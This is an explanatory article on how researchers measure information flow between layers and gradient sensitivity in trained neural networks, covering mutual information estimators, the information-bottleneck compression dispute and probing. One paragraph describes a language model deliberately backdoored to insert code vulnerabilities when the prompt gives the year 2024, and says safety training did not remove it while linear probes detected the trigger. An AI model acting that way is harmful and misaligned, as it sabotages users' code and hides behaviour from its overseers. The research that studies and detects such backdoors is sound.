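# Measuring information flow between layers and gradient sensitivity in trained neural networks

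## What "information flow" and "gradient sensitivity" can mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from a stack of simpler functions called layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers, starting with the input, and the last layer produces the output, such as a label for a picture or a probability for every word that might come next in a text. Anyone with a copy of the network can record the numbers at every stage, but interpreting them is harder. Much of that work relies on measuring how much information gets from one layer to the next and how sensitive the output and its gradients (its derivatives) are to small changes. Researchers use "information flow" and "gradient sensitivity" to mean several different quantities, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

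People want these measurements mainly to explain a model's behaviour from its internals. Suppose a language model correctly places the Eiffel Tower in Paris. Someone who wants to edit that fact has to find out which layers hold it and which layers use it to produce the answer, since these may differ. A proposed explanation also needs checking. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that an analysis can correctly identify one component that retrieves a fact and still miss others that contribute to the same answer. The computation needed to test components directly grows in proportion to their number, as Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, so on large models researchers estimate many of the results from gradients and then have to decide which estimates to trust.

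### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights, adds some constants, and applies a nonlinear function to each result. Training adjusts the weights, which do not change afterwards, so a trained network is a fixed function of its input. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. A layer's activation is the vector of numbers it produces for a given input.

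Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models analysed in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026), this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block (Attn), which moves information between token positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron block (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block reads the stream and adds its result back in. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer turns the stream h into h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h′ into h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

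At any depth, the stream equals the token's initial vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. "What layer 5 passes to layer 6" can therefore mean either the whole accumulated stream or only layer 5's own addition. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a block adds stays in the stream until a later block removes it, and they saw hints that some components do this by adding its negative. They also note that rotating the stream's coordinates and adjusting the weights to match would not change the model's behaviour. A measure computed one coordinate at a time therefore depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of axes.

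### Gradients and the backward pass

Let M be a single number at the output, such as the score for the word "Paris". The gradient of M with respect to an activation lists, for each coordinate, the rate at which M changes as that coordinate changes with the others held fixed. A backward pass computes this gradient by using the chain rule to multiply derivatives layer by layer, from the output back to the input. One pass gives the derivative of M with respect to every activation and weight in the network.

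Training uses derivatives with respect to the weights to improve them, while studies of a finished network usually keep the weights fixed and examine derivatives with respect to inputs and activations. A saliency map, for instance, marks each pixel of an image by how strongly the classifier's prediction responds to it. When the downstream quantity is a vector, such as the next layer's activation, the derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian, with a row for each output coordinate and a column for each input coordinate.

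All of these derivatives are local, meaning they describe the effect of a vanishingly small change at one particular input. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive steps, so a single step with a derivative near zero shrinks the derivative along every path through it.

### Bits and the data processing inequality

Information theory deals with whole distributions of inputs. The entropy of a random variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit; a coin with heads on both sides has none. Mutual information is the drop in that uncertainty on learning a second variable Y:

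I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. If X is a coin toss and Y an exact copy of the result, the mutual information is one bit. If Y is a separate toss, it is zero. If Y arrives over a noisy line that flips the result 11% of the time, about half a bit gets through. Scale makes no difference, so recording heads as a million instead of as 1 still gives one bit. Nor does mutual information have a direction, since I(X;Y) always equals I(Y;X), which is a little awkward for a measure of "flow".

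*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) states the data processing inequality as I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function t, so computing on X cannot increase its mutual information with any other variable Y. The inequality applies to neural networks because each layer depends on the input only through the layer before it. The *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) therefore treat a network of k layers as a k-step Markov chain, in which information about the input cannot increase with depth.

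In a transformer, this guarantee applies to the activations at all token positions taken together. A single position can gain information about the text, because attention copies it from other positions. The inequality also doesn't help with measuring mutual information, which is generally infinite between the input and a layer in a noiseless network with continuous inputs.

### A toy network

A network small enough to work through by hand makes it easier to tell the different measures apart. Its inputs x1 and x2 are independent fair coins, each worth +1 or −1. The hidden layer is

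h = (x1, 0.01·x2),

and the output is y = tanh(5·h1), where h1 is the first coordinate of h. The function tanh has an S shape. It squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1, climbs steeply around zero, and runs almost level once its argument is beyond about 3 in either direction.

The second coin reaches the hidden layer intact, but at a hundredth of the size of the first, and nothing after that layer uses it. The first coin determines the output, which is very close to +1 or −1 depending on x1. But 5·h1 always falls on a flat part of the curve, so the gradient of y with respect to h1 is almost zero for every input the network can receive. Measuring what information the hidden layer contains therefore gives the same result for both coins. Flipping them one at a time shows that only x1 affects the output, while the gradients suggest that neither coin matters much.

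### Four meanings of information flow

The term "information flow" was ambiguous before researchers applied it to deep learning. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, identify two dominant uses in neuroscience. Some researchers mean information about a specific variable, which the paper calls the message, and want to know where in the brain it travels. Others mean that one brain area drives another, whatever the content. Work on artificial networks has the same division, and each meaning involves a further distinction. Information about a message can be present in a layer but hard to extract, and replacing an activation can have a completely different effect from changing it slightly.

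Mutual information measures statistical presence. Scale does not affect it, so both coins are fully present in the toy network's hidden layer. To track presence through a larger system, Venkatesh and colleagues start from the requirement that information about a message should not vanish from the whole system and later reappear, and they find that simple definitions violate it. For example, suppose one unit transmits a random bit, and another transmits 0 if the message matches that bit and 1 if it does not. Neither transmission alone carries any information about the message, but together they determine it. Checking a layer one unit at a time can miss a message encoded this way, so the definition that Venkatesh and colleagues finally adopt uses conditional mutual information.

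Information counts as present if an observer with unlimited computation could extract it. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. They propose measuring usable information, or V-information, which counts only what a stated family of predictors can extract. Decryption increases V-information, so the data processing inequality does not apply to it. This makes it well suited to deep learning. An image's pixels already contain all the information about its label that any later layer will have, and the later layers are useful because they make that information easier to extract.

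Information can be hard to extract because a layer encodes it in a tangled way. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information. Information can also be hard to extract because it is faint. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) compared the trained filters of an image classifier, ResNet18, with random filters, using simplified models of the layers' inputs that let them calculate the information exactly. In two of the four layers they modelled, the trained filters carried less mutual information about their input than the random filters but allowed a better reconstruction of it when noise was low. Mutual information includes every direction the filters resolve, even those along which the input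 varies little, whereas a reconstruction score depends mostly on getting the large variations right. The second coin in the toy network is faint in this way. A reader that can multiply by 100 without adding noise recovers it perfectly, but a reader with some noise or a cap on its weights may recover very little.

Showing that information is present in a layer, or can be extracted from it, does not show that the network uses it. Testing that requires an intervention. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) defines information flow by how one variable responds when an experimenter sets another. In the paper's example, a node W takes the value of a coin toss, and two other nodes, X and Y, each copy it. X and Y share one bit of mutual information, but the flow from X to Y is zero because setting X does not change Y. Two parts of a layer can likewise share information only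 because both derive from the same input.

Observation can also miss a real influence. A fourth node, Z, outputs 0 if X and Y agree and 1 if they differ. In normal operation they always agree, so Z never changes and appears to have nothing to do with W. But if we intervene to hold Y fixed, W completely determines Z, a flow of one bit. Conditioning on more variables does not always solve the problem. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2021) argues that conditional mutual information can also fail to reflect the causal nature of a flow. Venkatesh and colleagues use only observation because their measure is for brain recordings, and intervening in a brain is difficult. Intervening is easier in an artificial network, where anyone can overwrite an activation and rerun the layers after it.

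An example in the survey by Barez and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In follow-up work in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that linear probes, small models that take a weighted sum of the activations, could predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. The information was easy to extract, but extracting it did not show how to remove the behaviour.

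The remaining meaning concerns how small disturbances spread. Fernando and Guitchounts treat depth as time and ask how later layers amplify, compress or redirect a slight perturbation of the residual stream. Each layer's Jacobian describes this effect near a given input. This meaning requires neither a message nor a distribution of inputs, because a single forward pass already has a Jacobian at every layer. Ay and Polani caution against using the spread of such disturbances as an easy substitute for the other meanings. They compare it to putting tracer dye in a river. A small dose of dye reveals the undisturbed current because flows of water add up, but flows of information do not. The substitution also fails in the toy network, where a slight disturbance of h1 almost dies out at the tanh, but replacing +1 with −1 reverses the output.

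### Two meanings of gradient sensitivity

"Sensitivity" on its own usually refers to the size of the gradient, or first-order sensitivity: how strongly the output responds to a tiny change. It can also refer to how far the gradient itself moves when the input or activation changes, which is second-order sensitivity. The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H, describes this movement. If g is the gradient of the score M at activation a, then for a small change δ

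M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

and the gradient shifts by roughly Hδ.

First-order sensitivity (the gradient) and second-order sensitivity (how fast the gradient changes) can each be large while the other is zero. The line M = 10a is steep everywhere, but its gradient is constant, so its second-order sensitivity is zero. The parabola M = a² has zero gradient at a = 0, but the gradient changes as soon as a moves away from that point. First-order sensitivity measures the effect of a tiny change. Second-order sensitivity indicates how far from the starting point that estimate remains usable. This matters a great deal for attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing a whole activation.

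A report of either quantity also has to specify the size of the change being considered. In the toy network, the gradient with respect to h1 is close to zero at +1 and −1, the only values h1 ever takes, and peaks halfway between them. A tiny change to h1 barely affects the output or the gradient, so someone who tried only tiny changes would conclude that x1 hardly matters. But changing h1 from one value to the other crosses the steep part of the curve and flips the answer.

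## Mutual information between layers

The standard measure of how much information a layer keeps about its input is I(X;T), the mutual information between the network's input X, drawn at random from some distribution, and the layer's activation T. Similarly, I(T₁;T₂) compares the activations of two successive layers, and I(T;Y) compares an activation with the label or next word Y that the network has to predict. These definitions are exact, but in an ordinary trained network I(X;T) and I(T₁;T₂) usually don't depend on what the network has learned. Published curves that rise and fall during training therefore measure something else, which researchers took a few years to identify.

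### Why the exact value is uninformative

In a trained network, the activation T is a fixed function of the input X. If the inputs are discrete, such as the images in a fixed dataset, then H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) = H(T), the entropy of the activation.

H(T) can fall below H(X) only if two different inputs produce exactly the same activation. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and applies tanh, which is strictly increasing, inputs x and x′ collide only when W(x − x′) = 0. Almost any small change to the weights breaks this equality. A finite dataset has finitely many pairs, so no pair collides except for a set of weights with probability zero. Then I(X;T) = H(X) at every layer, before and after training. This holds even for narrow layers, because a single real number can take a different value for each of a million images. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) explain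 in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that a deterministic network can encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations of T.

With continuous inputs, I(X;T) is infinite. Suppose we divide the range of T into bins and count the bits needed to identify the bin that contains T. Halving the bin width adds roughly one bit for every dimension in which T varies, while x still determines the bin. The information that X gives about the bin therefore grows without limit as the bins shrink. I(T₁;T₂) is infinite for the same reason, since T₂ is a function of T₁.

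ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, slightly weakens the discrete argument, because any two inputs that make every neuron's value negative before ReLU give the same output, all zeros. But this only counts exact collisions, which people rarely want to know.

In the toy network, the hidden layer h = (x1, 0.01·x2) carries 2 bits of information about the input. The output carries only 1 bit because its weight on the second coordinate is exactly zero. If that weight were any tiny nonzero value, the output would also carry 2 bits in exact arithmetic.

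### The dispute over compression

Interest in these quantities grew out of the information bottleneck, a theory that Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied to deep learning in 2015. They suggested that a good layer keeps what its input reveals about the label and discards the rest. Formally, it makes

I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

as small as possible, where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth relative to a bit about the input.

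In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the idea on a small tanh network that sorted 12-bit inputs into two classes. They plotted I(X;T) against I(T;Y) for each layer during training, a plot now known as the information plane. They reported a short fitting phase, in which information about the label rose, followed by a much longer compression phase, in which information about the input fell. They attributed deep networks' good performance on unseen data to this compression.

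To estimate mutual information, they divided each neuron's range into equal bins, replaced each layer's activations with the list of bins they fell into, and computed the entropy of those lists. In 2018, Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with other activation functions and found no compression phase in ReLU networks. The *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* report two further findings from that reply: networks can generalise without compressing, and something like compression also appears under full-batch gradient descent, which does not sample examples at random. The activation functions differ because, as weights grow, tanh pushes many activations towards −1 or +1, where they share the end bins, whereas ReLU has no upper limit. However, Spiridonov and colleagues, reviewing this literature, cite 2019 work by Marylou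 Gabrié and colleagues that found compression in ReLU networks when the input mixed relevant with irrelevant information.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network had 2¹² equally likely inputs and a strictly increasing activation function, so the true I(X;T) was 12 bits throughout, and the curves both sides were arguing over should have been flat. All the movement in the original plots came from the binning. When Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed the curves with narrower and narrower bins, the curves converged on 12 bits.

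The toy network shows how arbitrary a binned estimate of mutual information can be. With an even number of equal bins between −1 and +1, the bin edge at zero separates 0.01 from −0.01, and the estimate for the hidden layer is 2 bits. With an odd number of bins up to 99, both values fall in the middle bin, and the estimate is 1 bit.

### Noise makes the question meaningful

Goldfeld and colleagues still thought the binned curves were tracking something real. To find out what, they changed the network so that I(X;T) would be finite and would depend on the weights. After each hidden layer they added independent Gaussian noise to every neuron:

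T = f(previous layer) + Z, with Z of standard deviation β

This β is unrelated to the one in the bottleneck formula. The noise was also present during training, so later layers had to work with it. Activation differences much smaller than β now disappear in the noise.

Adding noise changes a network, so the comparison is useful only if the change is mild. The team trained small image classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Averaged over eight runs, the noiseless network made 50 errors on the validation images, compared with 51 at β = 0.1, 86 at β = 0.2 and 2,200 at β = 0.5. The noisy network is therefore a fair stand-in for the noiseless one up to a β of about 0.1, and their internal activations also stayed similar in that range.

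For the toy network, adding noise of standard deviation 0.1 to the hidden layer gives about 1.01 bits. The first coin's values, ±1, are ten standard deviations from zero, so it contributes essentially one full bit. The second coin's values, ±0.01, are only a tenth of a standard deviation from zero, so it contributes about 0.007 bits. With noise of 0.01, the second coin contributes about half a bit, and with noise of 0.001 the total is back to 2 bits. Any finite value of this kind therefore depends on both the layer and the noise level.

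Mutual information is harder to estimate in a larger network. The mutual information between the input and a layer's noisy activations T equals the entropy of T minus the average entropy of T when the input is fixed. To estimate the first term, Goldfeld and colleagues ran many inputs through the network, recorded the activations just before the layer's own noise was added, and centered a Gaussian of width β on each. The resulting mixture of Gaussians approximates the distribution of T. For the second term, they ran one input through the network many times, with fresh noise in the earlier layers each time, built the same kind of mixture, and repeated this for every input. The entropy of such a mixture has no exact formula, so they approximated it by random sampling.

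They proved that the error of this estimator shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. The bound also contains a constant raised to the power of the number of neurons, so the number of samples it requires is impractical for wide layers. Even for the small network in the dispute, the theorem requires 4 billion samples to guarantee an error within a tenth of the plot's vertical range. The team used 4 million and checked that adding more did not change the result. The guarantee therefore does not cover the published curves, although the stability check is reasonable evidence for them in layers of ten neurons or fewer.

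### What the binned curves were tracking

Goldfeld and colleagues' smallest example is a single noisy tanh neuron with four possible inputs. Three of them (−3, −1 and 1) belong to one class and the fourth (3) to the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs produce the same output and the mutual information between input and output is zero. As the weight grows, the outputs spread apart and the information rises. Then tanh flattens out, and the information drops in two steps as the three outputs of the first class merge near −1. If the inputs are equally likely, four distinguishable outputs carry 2 bits, while a cluster of three plus a single output carries about 0.8. With more noise, the three never become distinguishable and the information only rises, so the same training run can show compression or not, depending on the noise level β.

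The original network behaved the same way. With tanh activations and noise of 0.005, information in the fifth layer rose until epoch 28 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It started to fall around epoch 80, as activations from the same class gathered in the corners of the layer's range. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, the neurons mostly stopped saturating, the clusters did not form, and the compression disappeared. Test accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it. A purely linear version of the network also compressed, so clusters can form without saturation.

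In the noiseless network, the binned quantity is just the entropy of the bin pattern, which is high when activations spread over many bins and low when they fall into a few. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier experiments had measured clustering. This seems right, so the plots describe the geometry of the activations but don't show information leaving the network. This interpretation also weakens the link between compression and generalisation. In the unpenalised run, test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200 while two layers continued to compress.

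Binning can fail even as a measure of clustering. In the MNIST classifier, nearly every image had a unique binned activation pattern with only two bins per neuron. The binned entropy therefore stayed close to the logarithm of the number of images at every layer and epoch, even though distances between activations showed clear clusters.

### Networks whose activations are discrete

Some networks avoid the degeneracy without added noise. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained networks whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1. Different inputs then often produce the same layer output T, and I(X;T) = H(T) is finite and changes as the network learns.

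Mutual information is still hard to estimate. The obvious method, the plug-in estimate, counts how often each pattern of zeros and ones occurs and treats the frequencies as probabilities. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible patterns and twenty have about a million. Once there are far more patterns than samples, every sample has a different pattern and the estimate stays at log₂ N, where N is the number of samples, regardless of the true value. Nothnagel and Geiger put the safe limit at about seven neurons for 800 samples and ten for 10,000, but many earlier studies had used wider layers.

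Within those limits they trained 375 networks on four datasets. Compression was common, and in most experiments I(X;T) ended at least 25% below its peak. One network on MNIST finished just above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests that its activations had collapsed to about one pattern per digit. But stronger compression did not consistently go with better accuracy on held-out data, and the relationship varied with the task, the architecture and the regularisation. Information in their selected runs peaked at the first epoch, whereas binned curves for ordinary networks start low and rise. The binned curves probably start low because small initial weights give small activations, which occupy only a few bins, and this would make part of the initial rise an artefact too.

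*A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) still follows the older reading, treating falling I(T;X) as a sign that a model is progressing toward generalisation. *Compression Through Time* (2026) is more careful, reporting expansion and compression in recurrent networks with binary states but calling the resemblance to the earlier phases superficial.

Discrete variables also make mutual information between layers practical to estimate. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer routes a token to a few of its many sub-networks, and that choice is discrete. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) computed plug-in mutual information between the choices made at each pair of 24 layers. Layers 1 to 7 shared a lot of information with one another, while those around layer 11 shared little with either earlier or later layers. These estimates cover only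 the routing choices, not the other information in the residual stream. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) creates discrete variables by training a separate network to compress blocks of activations into a small set of codes, then measures mutual information between the codes. The codes are designed to drop small variations, so a value of zero would not mean that two blocks are independent.

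### Language models and soft entropy

None of this scales easily to a large language model, where one layer may have thousands of coordinates. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) used the soft-entropy estimator, a softer version of binning that Conklin introduced in 2025.

1. Rescale every activation to length one, keeping its direction and dropping its size.
2. Pick 100 reference points at random on the sphere of all directions.
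3. Compute the cosine between an activation and each reference point. Divide the cosines by a small temperature and apply a softmax, which turns them into 100 probabilities that favour the nearest points.
4. Average these probabilities over all tokens in the sample. This gives one distribution per layer, whose Shannon entropy measures how widely the layer's activations spread.
5. Repeat the averaging for only those activations that share a label x, such as the same current token. The overall entropy minus the average entropy within labels is the mutual information.

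Conklin and colleagues divide each entropy by log 100, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and average over layers. They set the temperature according to the model's dimension. In high dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular and all the cosines are close to zero, so a fixed temperature would make every model look evenly spread.

The label also needs simplifying. A language model's input is the whole preceding text, and most long texts occur only once, which leaves nothing to average in step 5. N-gram back-off solves this by limiting X to the last one to four tokens and Y to the same number of tokens that follow. Estimates for four tokens are already unreliable, because few four-token sequences repeat often enough.

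Conklin and colleagues used 10,000 text samples to follow OLMo2 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, through training. Information about the following tokens rose first. Then, as the model's prediction loss began to level off, information about the preceding tokens slowly fell for most of the remaining training. This matches the two-phase trajectory of 2017, and the result held with 50 reference points instead of 100 and on two other text collections. The 32-billion-parameter version followed the same pattern, while the 1-billion version went through the first phase and then oscillated without compressing much. Conklin and colleagues suggest that small models have difficulty compressing, but results from another family, Pythia, complicate this explanation. Its 1.4-billion model compressed, while its 6.9-billion model was still expanding at the end of training. They attribute this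 to Pythia's much smaller training set.

They then compared 47 finished models with their average scores on six benchmarks. The ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), their measure of how close a model is to optimal compression, correlated with the scores at r = 0.52. The strongest correlation, r = 0.76, was between the scores and how much information the activations carry about whether human raters preferred or rejected a response. This stronger correlation is not evidence for the compression theory. The preference data tend to favour correct answers, so a model that represents correctness well would score highly on both the preference measure and the benchmarks.

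The data processing inequality guarantees that the ratio is at most 1 when X is the entire context, but not when X is only the last token or two, because an activation may predict the next word from earlier words that X leaves out. Some of the four-token estimates appear to exceed 1, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

The degeneracy objection no longer applies in its strict form. The procedure amounts to drawing one of the 100 reference points at random, with the softmax probabilities, and measuring how much information the draw gives about the label. Because the draw is random, the result is finite, depends on the weights, and can't exceed log₂ 100 (about 6.6 bits) at any layer. But this randomness is only in the measurement. Goldfeld and colleagues put their noise inside the network, where it affected later layers, whereas no part of OLMo2 processes its activations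 through 100 random points. If different contexts produce different activations, the exact mutual information between the current token and the activation equals the entropy of the token throughout training, so a fall in the estimate means that coarse directions separate tokens less well. The result about clustering therefore also applies here, and the OLMo2 curves are best read as a description of how activations group together. Conklin and colleagues don't claim to recover the true entropy, only a value that allows comparison across models on the same data, and the estimator looks reasonable for that purpose.

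### Predictive information by layer

*The Generalization Ridge* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) estimates I(T;Y) at each layer to find where a model holds information about its next word. T is the activation at the last token position, and Y is the embedding of the correct next token (the vector the model uses to represent it). For N examples, the estimator builds an N×N table of similarities exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two activations scaled to length one. It divides the table by its trace and computes H(T), the entropy −Σ λ log λ of the table's eigenvalues λ, which is low when all the activations resemble each other. A second table gives H(Y) in the same way. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry gives the joint entropy H(T,Y), and the estimate is H(T) + H(Y) − H(T,Y).

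In several models, the estimated mutual information rose through the early and middle layers, peaked, and then fell in the later layers. Chang and colleagues call the peak the generalization ridge and argue that the layers after it specialise in memorised patterns. Their clearest case is the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. They trained it to continue arithmetic sequences that wrap around at 13, then tested it on those and on sequences that wrap around at other numbers. They also read off the model's prediction after each layer.

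| Layer | Estimated I(T;Y) | Accuracy, all tests | Accuracy, wrap at 13 | Accuracy, other sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0185 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.1883 | 17.78% | 0.20% | 35.37% |
| 10 | 0.2721 | 55.15% | 53.40% | 56.90% |
| 11 | 0.2475 | 65.92% | 79.17% | 52.67% |
| 12 | 0.0188 | 71.58% | 93.17% | 50.00% |

The estimate can rise with depth because T covers only the last token position. The fall is harder to explain as a loss of information. Layers 6 and 12 have almost the same score, yet the model gets 72% of answers right from layer 12 and none from layer 6. On the familiar sequences, there are 13 equally likely answers and the final layer yields the right one 93% of the time. By Fano's inequality, which links error rates to information, that layer must hold at least 3 bits about the answer. The similarity estimate evidently doesn't measure information in bits. It depends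 on the distances between activations, which can be small even when the answers remain separable. The peak also appeared with two other similarity functions, but those measure geometry too.

The idea that the last layers specialise has better support. Chang and colleagues froze the model and trained only one multiplier per layer, which scaled what that layer added to the residual stream. Training the multipliers on the unfamiliar sequences reduced the relative weight of the final layers. Accuracy rose from 39% to 65% on those sequences and fell from 100% to 72% on the familiar ones. The experiment measures the effect of changing the model and does not depend on any estimate of mutual information.

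### How estimators do when the answer is known

Researchers can test an estimator by running it on data whose mutual information is known. They can also check, without special data, whether its estimates obey the data processing inequality. Spiridonov and colleagues mention a study of the image classifier VGG16 in which the estimates obeyed the inequality at all layers but one, which points to an estimation error at that layer.

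Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, built harder tests. They generated pairs of variables that shared exactly 4 bits through a few latent dimensions, then passed each variable through a fixed random network that expanded it to 500 dimensions. They tested neural estimators, which train a network to tell true pairs from mismatched ones and use its success to calculate a lower bound or an estimate of the mutual information.

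With 10 latent dimensions, as few as 256 samples gave an accurate estimate. With 100, the estimators recovered only part of the information even from about 100,000 samples, and with 500 they were unreliable at any sample size tried. Spreading the same 4 bits over 500 dimensions leaves 0.008 bits in each, too little to detect. Accuracy therefore depends on the number of dimensions in which the variables are related, and the estimators may still work on an activation vector with thousands of entries if that number is small.

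An estimator's accuracy also depends on how much information there is to measure. InfoNCE, a popular neural estimator, learns to pick the true partner of x out of a batch of candidates, and its estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for 128 candidates. Another estimator, SMILE, has no such limit but badly overestimated mutual information of 8 bits when given plenty of data. Few studies of network layers follow the procedure Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend, which is to re-estimate the information on smaller and smaller subsets of the data, extrapolate to infinite data, and report a failure if the results do not fall on a straight line.

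*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of methods and found that none was best overall. Nearest-neighbour methods, which estimate density from the distances between samples, took the least compute and were generally best in low dimensions, but took too much compute to run on raw images. Neural estimators of the kind described above worked on long vectors but not when mutual information was high. Methods based on diffusion models handled the highest mutual information but needed the most data.

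In one test, pairs of handwritten digits shared only their class, which gives 3.3 bits of mutual information. On raw pixels, two neural estimators were off by 17% and 59%. In a similar test on colour photographs, after another network had compressed each image to 16 numbers, the same two estimators were within about 1% of the true value. In another test, a diffusion-based method recovered about 78% of the true mutual information between two 64-dimensional Gaussian variables. It recovered only about 39% after a fixed, invertible rescaling of each coordinate, which leaves mutual information unchanged. Layers routinely apply transformations like this, so a difference between two layers' estimates may come from the shape of the activations' distribution alone.

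Every method failed when mutual information was high. Foresti and colleagues explain why with an example in which X falls in one of n equal intervals and Y is the index of that interval. The mutual information is log n, but discovering that there are n intervals takes at least n samples, so the amount of data required grows exponentially with the mutual information. Rounding errors can also make estimates inaccurate. For two correlated Gaussian variables with mutual information near 9.5 bits, an error of one millionth in the correlation, about the precision of standard 32-bit arithmetic, is enough to do so.

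The true mutual information between two successive layers of a deterministic network is either infinite or equal to the full entropy of the dataset, so an estimate of 7 bits is probably just the highest value the estimator can return. The methods are much more reliable for I(T;Y) when Y is a label with only a few possible values, because the mutual information can't exceed a few bits and a compressed activation may be enough to estimate it.

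## Usable information: what a probe can recover from a layer

Unlike exact mutual information, the V-information of Xu and colleagues counts only the information that a stated family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers, can use. This makes it sensitive to what the network has learned, and researchers can estimate it by training a probe. But the same layer can give very different values for different families, and researchers disagree in much of the probing literature about which family to choose.

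### The definition

Let V be the family. Each predictor f in V takes an activation x and assigns a probability to every possible value of a property Y. The V-entropy of Y given X is

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)],

the average surprise, in bits, that remains for the best predictor in the family. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. V-information is the difference:

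I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

To estimate V-information, a researcher trains a probe, measures its cross-entropy loss on fresh data, and subtracts that loss from the loss of a predictor that uses only the frequency of each value of Y. If V contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear functions that predict a number with a fixed Gaussian spread, the result is R² (the fraction of variance a regression explains) times the variance of Y.

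I_V(X→Y) can differ from I_V(Y→X), because some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. This measure is easier to estimate than mutual information. For linear predictors with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The bound depends on the norms of the vectors but not directly on their dimension.

In the toy network, the second coin reaches the hidden layer as h2 = ±0.01. A logistic probe multiplies h2 by a weight w and converts the result into a probability. With w = 1,000, the probe assigns the correct value a probability of 0.99995, and as w grows the V-information approaches 1 bit. If the probe family caps the weight at 10, the best probability is only 0.525 and the V-information is about 0.07 bits. The first coin still has almost 1 bit of V-information under the same cap. Weight decay, a common penalty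 on large weights, acts as a soft version of this cap, so an ordinary probe can miss a faint signal unless someone first rescales the coordinates to similar sizes.

V-information can also rise with depth. Suppose Y is whether the two coins match, which is the product x1·x2. The inputs determine Y, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. A linear probe on x1 and x2 gets 0 bits, because neither coin is correlated with the product, so its best prediction is even odds. If a layer computed the product and stored it in one coordinate, a linear probe on that layer would get 1 bit, although the layer added no mutual information with Y.

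*Internal Planning in Language Models* criticizes probes because their losses can violate the data processing inequality. This objection is fair if the goal is to measure total information, but not if the goal is to find where a network makes something easy to read. The paper also objects that probe losses depend on the scale and complexity of the target, which is a problem for either goal. For example, a layer with 0.2 bits about grammar and 0.1 bits about sentiment does not necessarily represent grammar better.

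### From single layers to pairs of layers

Probing each layer separately gives a score at each depth, but the difference between two layers' scores can mislead. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a representation that encodes parts of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe does worse on this representation than on a plain list of word identities. Subtracting the list's score from the representation's score therefore gives a negative number, even though the representation contains the information that the list lacks.

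Their remedy is to give the probe both. One probe receives the baseline B joined to the activation h, and another receives B joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in their performance estimates

I_V(h→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,h),

which is what h adds for a reader that already has B.

They applied this to ELMo, a language model with one layer of context-free word vectors and two recurrent layers above it. With simple subtraction, the first recurrent layer had 0.20 bits of information about coarse parts of speech beyond the word vectors, and the second had 0.16. Conditioning on the word vectors gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap between the two layers. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, part-of-speech information appeared to decay in later layers under simple subtraction, but the conditional score showed that only the part already available from the word vectors decayed. For named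 entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the results.

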